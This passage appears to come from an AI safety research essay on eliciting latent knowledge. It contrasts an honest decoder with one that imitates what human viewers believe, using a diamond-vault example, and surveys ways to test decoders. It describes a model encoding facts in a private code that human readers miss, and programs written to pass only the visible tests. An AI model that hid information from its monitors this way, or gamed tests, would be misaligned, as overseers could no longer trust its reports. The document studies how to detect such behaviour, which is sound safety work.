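The two translators disagree only when the camera misleads people, which is when people need the translator. More human labels don't help if people base them on the same video. If 10 of 10,000 training cases involve a photograph that viewers don't detect, people will label all 10 "yes". The translator that imitates viewers will match every label and the honest one will match only 99.9%, so training will slightly favor the imitator.

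Scale could make this worse. If a larger system represents the vault in concepts that people don't have, translating them becomes more complicated, but working out what a viewer would believe may be no harder than before. Training that favors simple solutions would then favor imitating the viewer. Language models may be especially prone to this, because pretraining has already taught them to predict what people would write about almost anything. A model's grasp of human concepts is an advantage in the human-text argument, but here it makes it easier for a translator to give the answer that people expect.

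### Testing which translator it is

Current decoders avoid part of the problem. For example, when a label comes from an instruction to talk like a pirate, it is true regardless of what anyone believed. But this works only for questions that people can already answer. The decoder's answers to other questions depend on how it generalizes.

Natural language autoencoders learn mainly by reconstructing activations. This favors descriptions that mention the theft, because the activation presumably differs when a theft has occurred. But a description can encode the difference without stating it. The first model might write "the diamond is resting in its case" after a theft and "the diamond is in its case" otherwise. If the second model has learned that "resting" signals a theft, it can reconstruct both activations correctly, while a human reader will think the diamond is still there in both cases.

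Researchers can check for this kind of code by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the model that wrote them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the original and an independent reconstructor, and judges each claim in a description separately instead of approving the text as a whole. A much lower score from the independent reconstructor would suggest that the original pair had developed a private code. The comparison is little help in detecting the imitation of viewers, since both reconstructors can use a false belief in plain English equally easily.

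To detect imitation, researchers need cases where they know the truth and a reader of the text would not, such as the invented biographies and secret words. A decoder that only worked out what a reader would believe could not name a word that the text never mentions, so the 21% success rate is evidence that the decoder sometimes does more than imitate.

Another approach is to change the activations and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps the list of candidate concepts fixed, swaps the activation, and checks that the ranking changes. For the vault, the test would have to swap two activations that predict the same video, one with the diamond present and one with the photograph. Otherwise a translator that imitates viewers would pass, because its answers also depend on the activations, which it uses to work out what the viewers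 see.

In programming, a realistic version of the photograph is a program that contains only the answers to the visible tests. It looks correct to anyone who sees only those results, but hidden tests show that it isn't. Researchers could train a decoder only on cases where the visible and hidden tests agree, then ask it whether such programs work. If it answered yes for programs that the model had written to pass the visible tests without working, it would probably be reporting what the visible results suggest.

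All these tests depend on someone knowing the truth in advance. Researchers can plant a secret word or hold back some tests, but they have no known answer to check against when a model assesses a drug whose harmful effects nobody will discover for thirty years. A decoder that had passed every planted test would deserve more trust in that case than one that hadn't. But the planted secrets have all been things that people have words for, and the model might classify the drug as safe based on something they have no words for.
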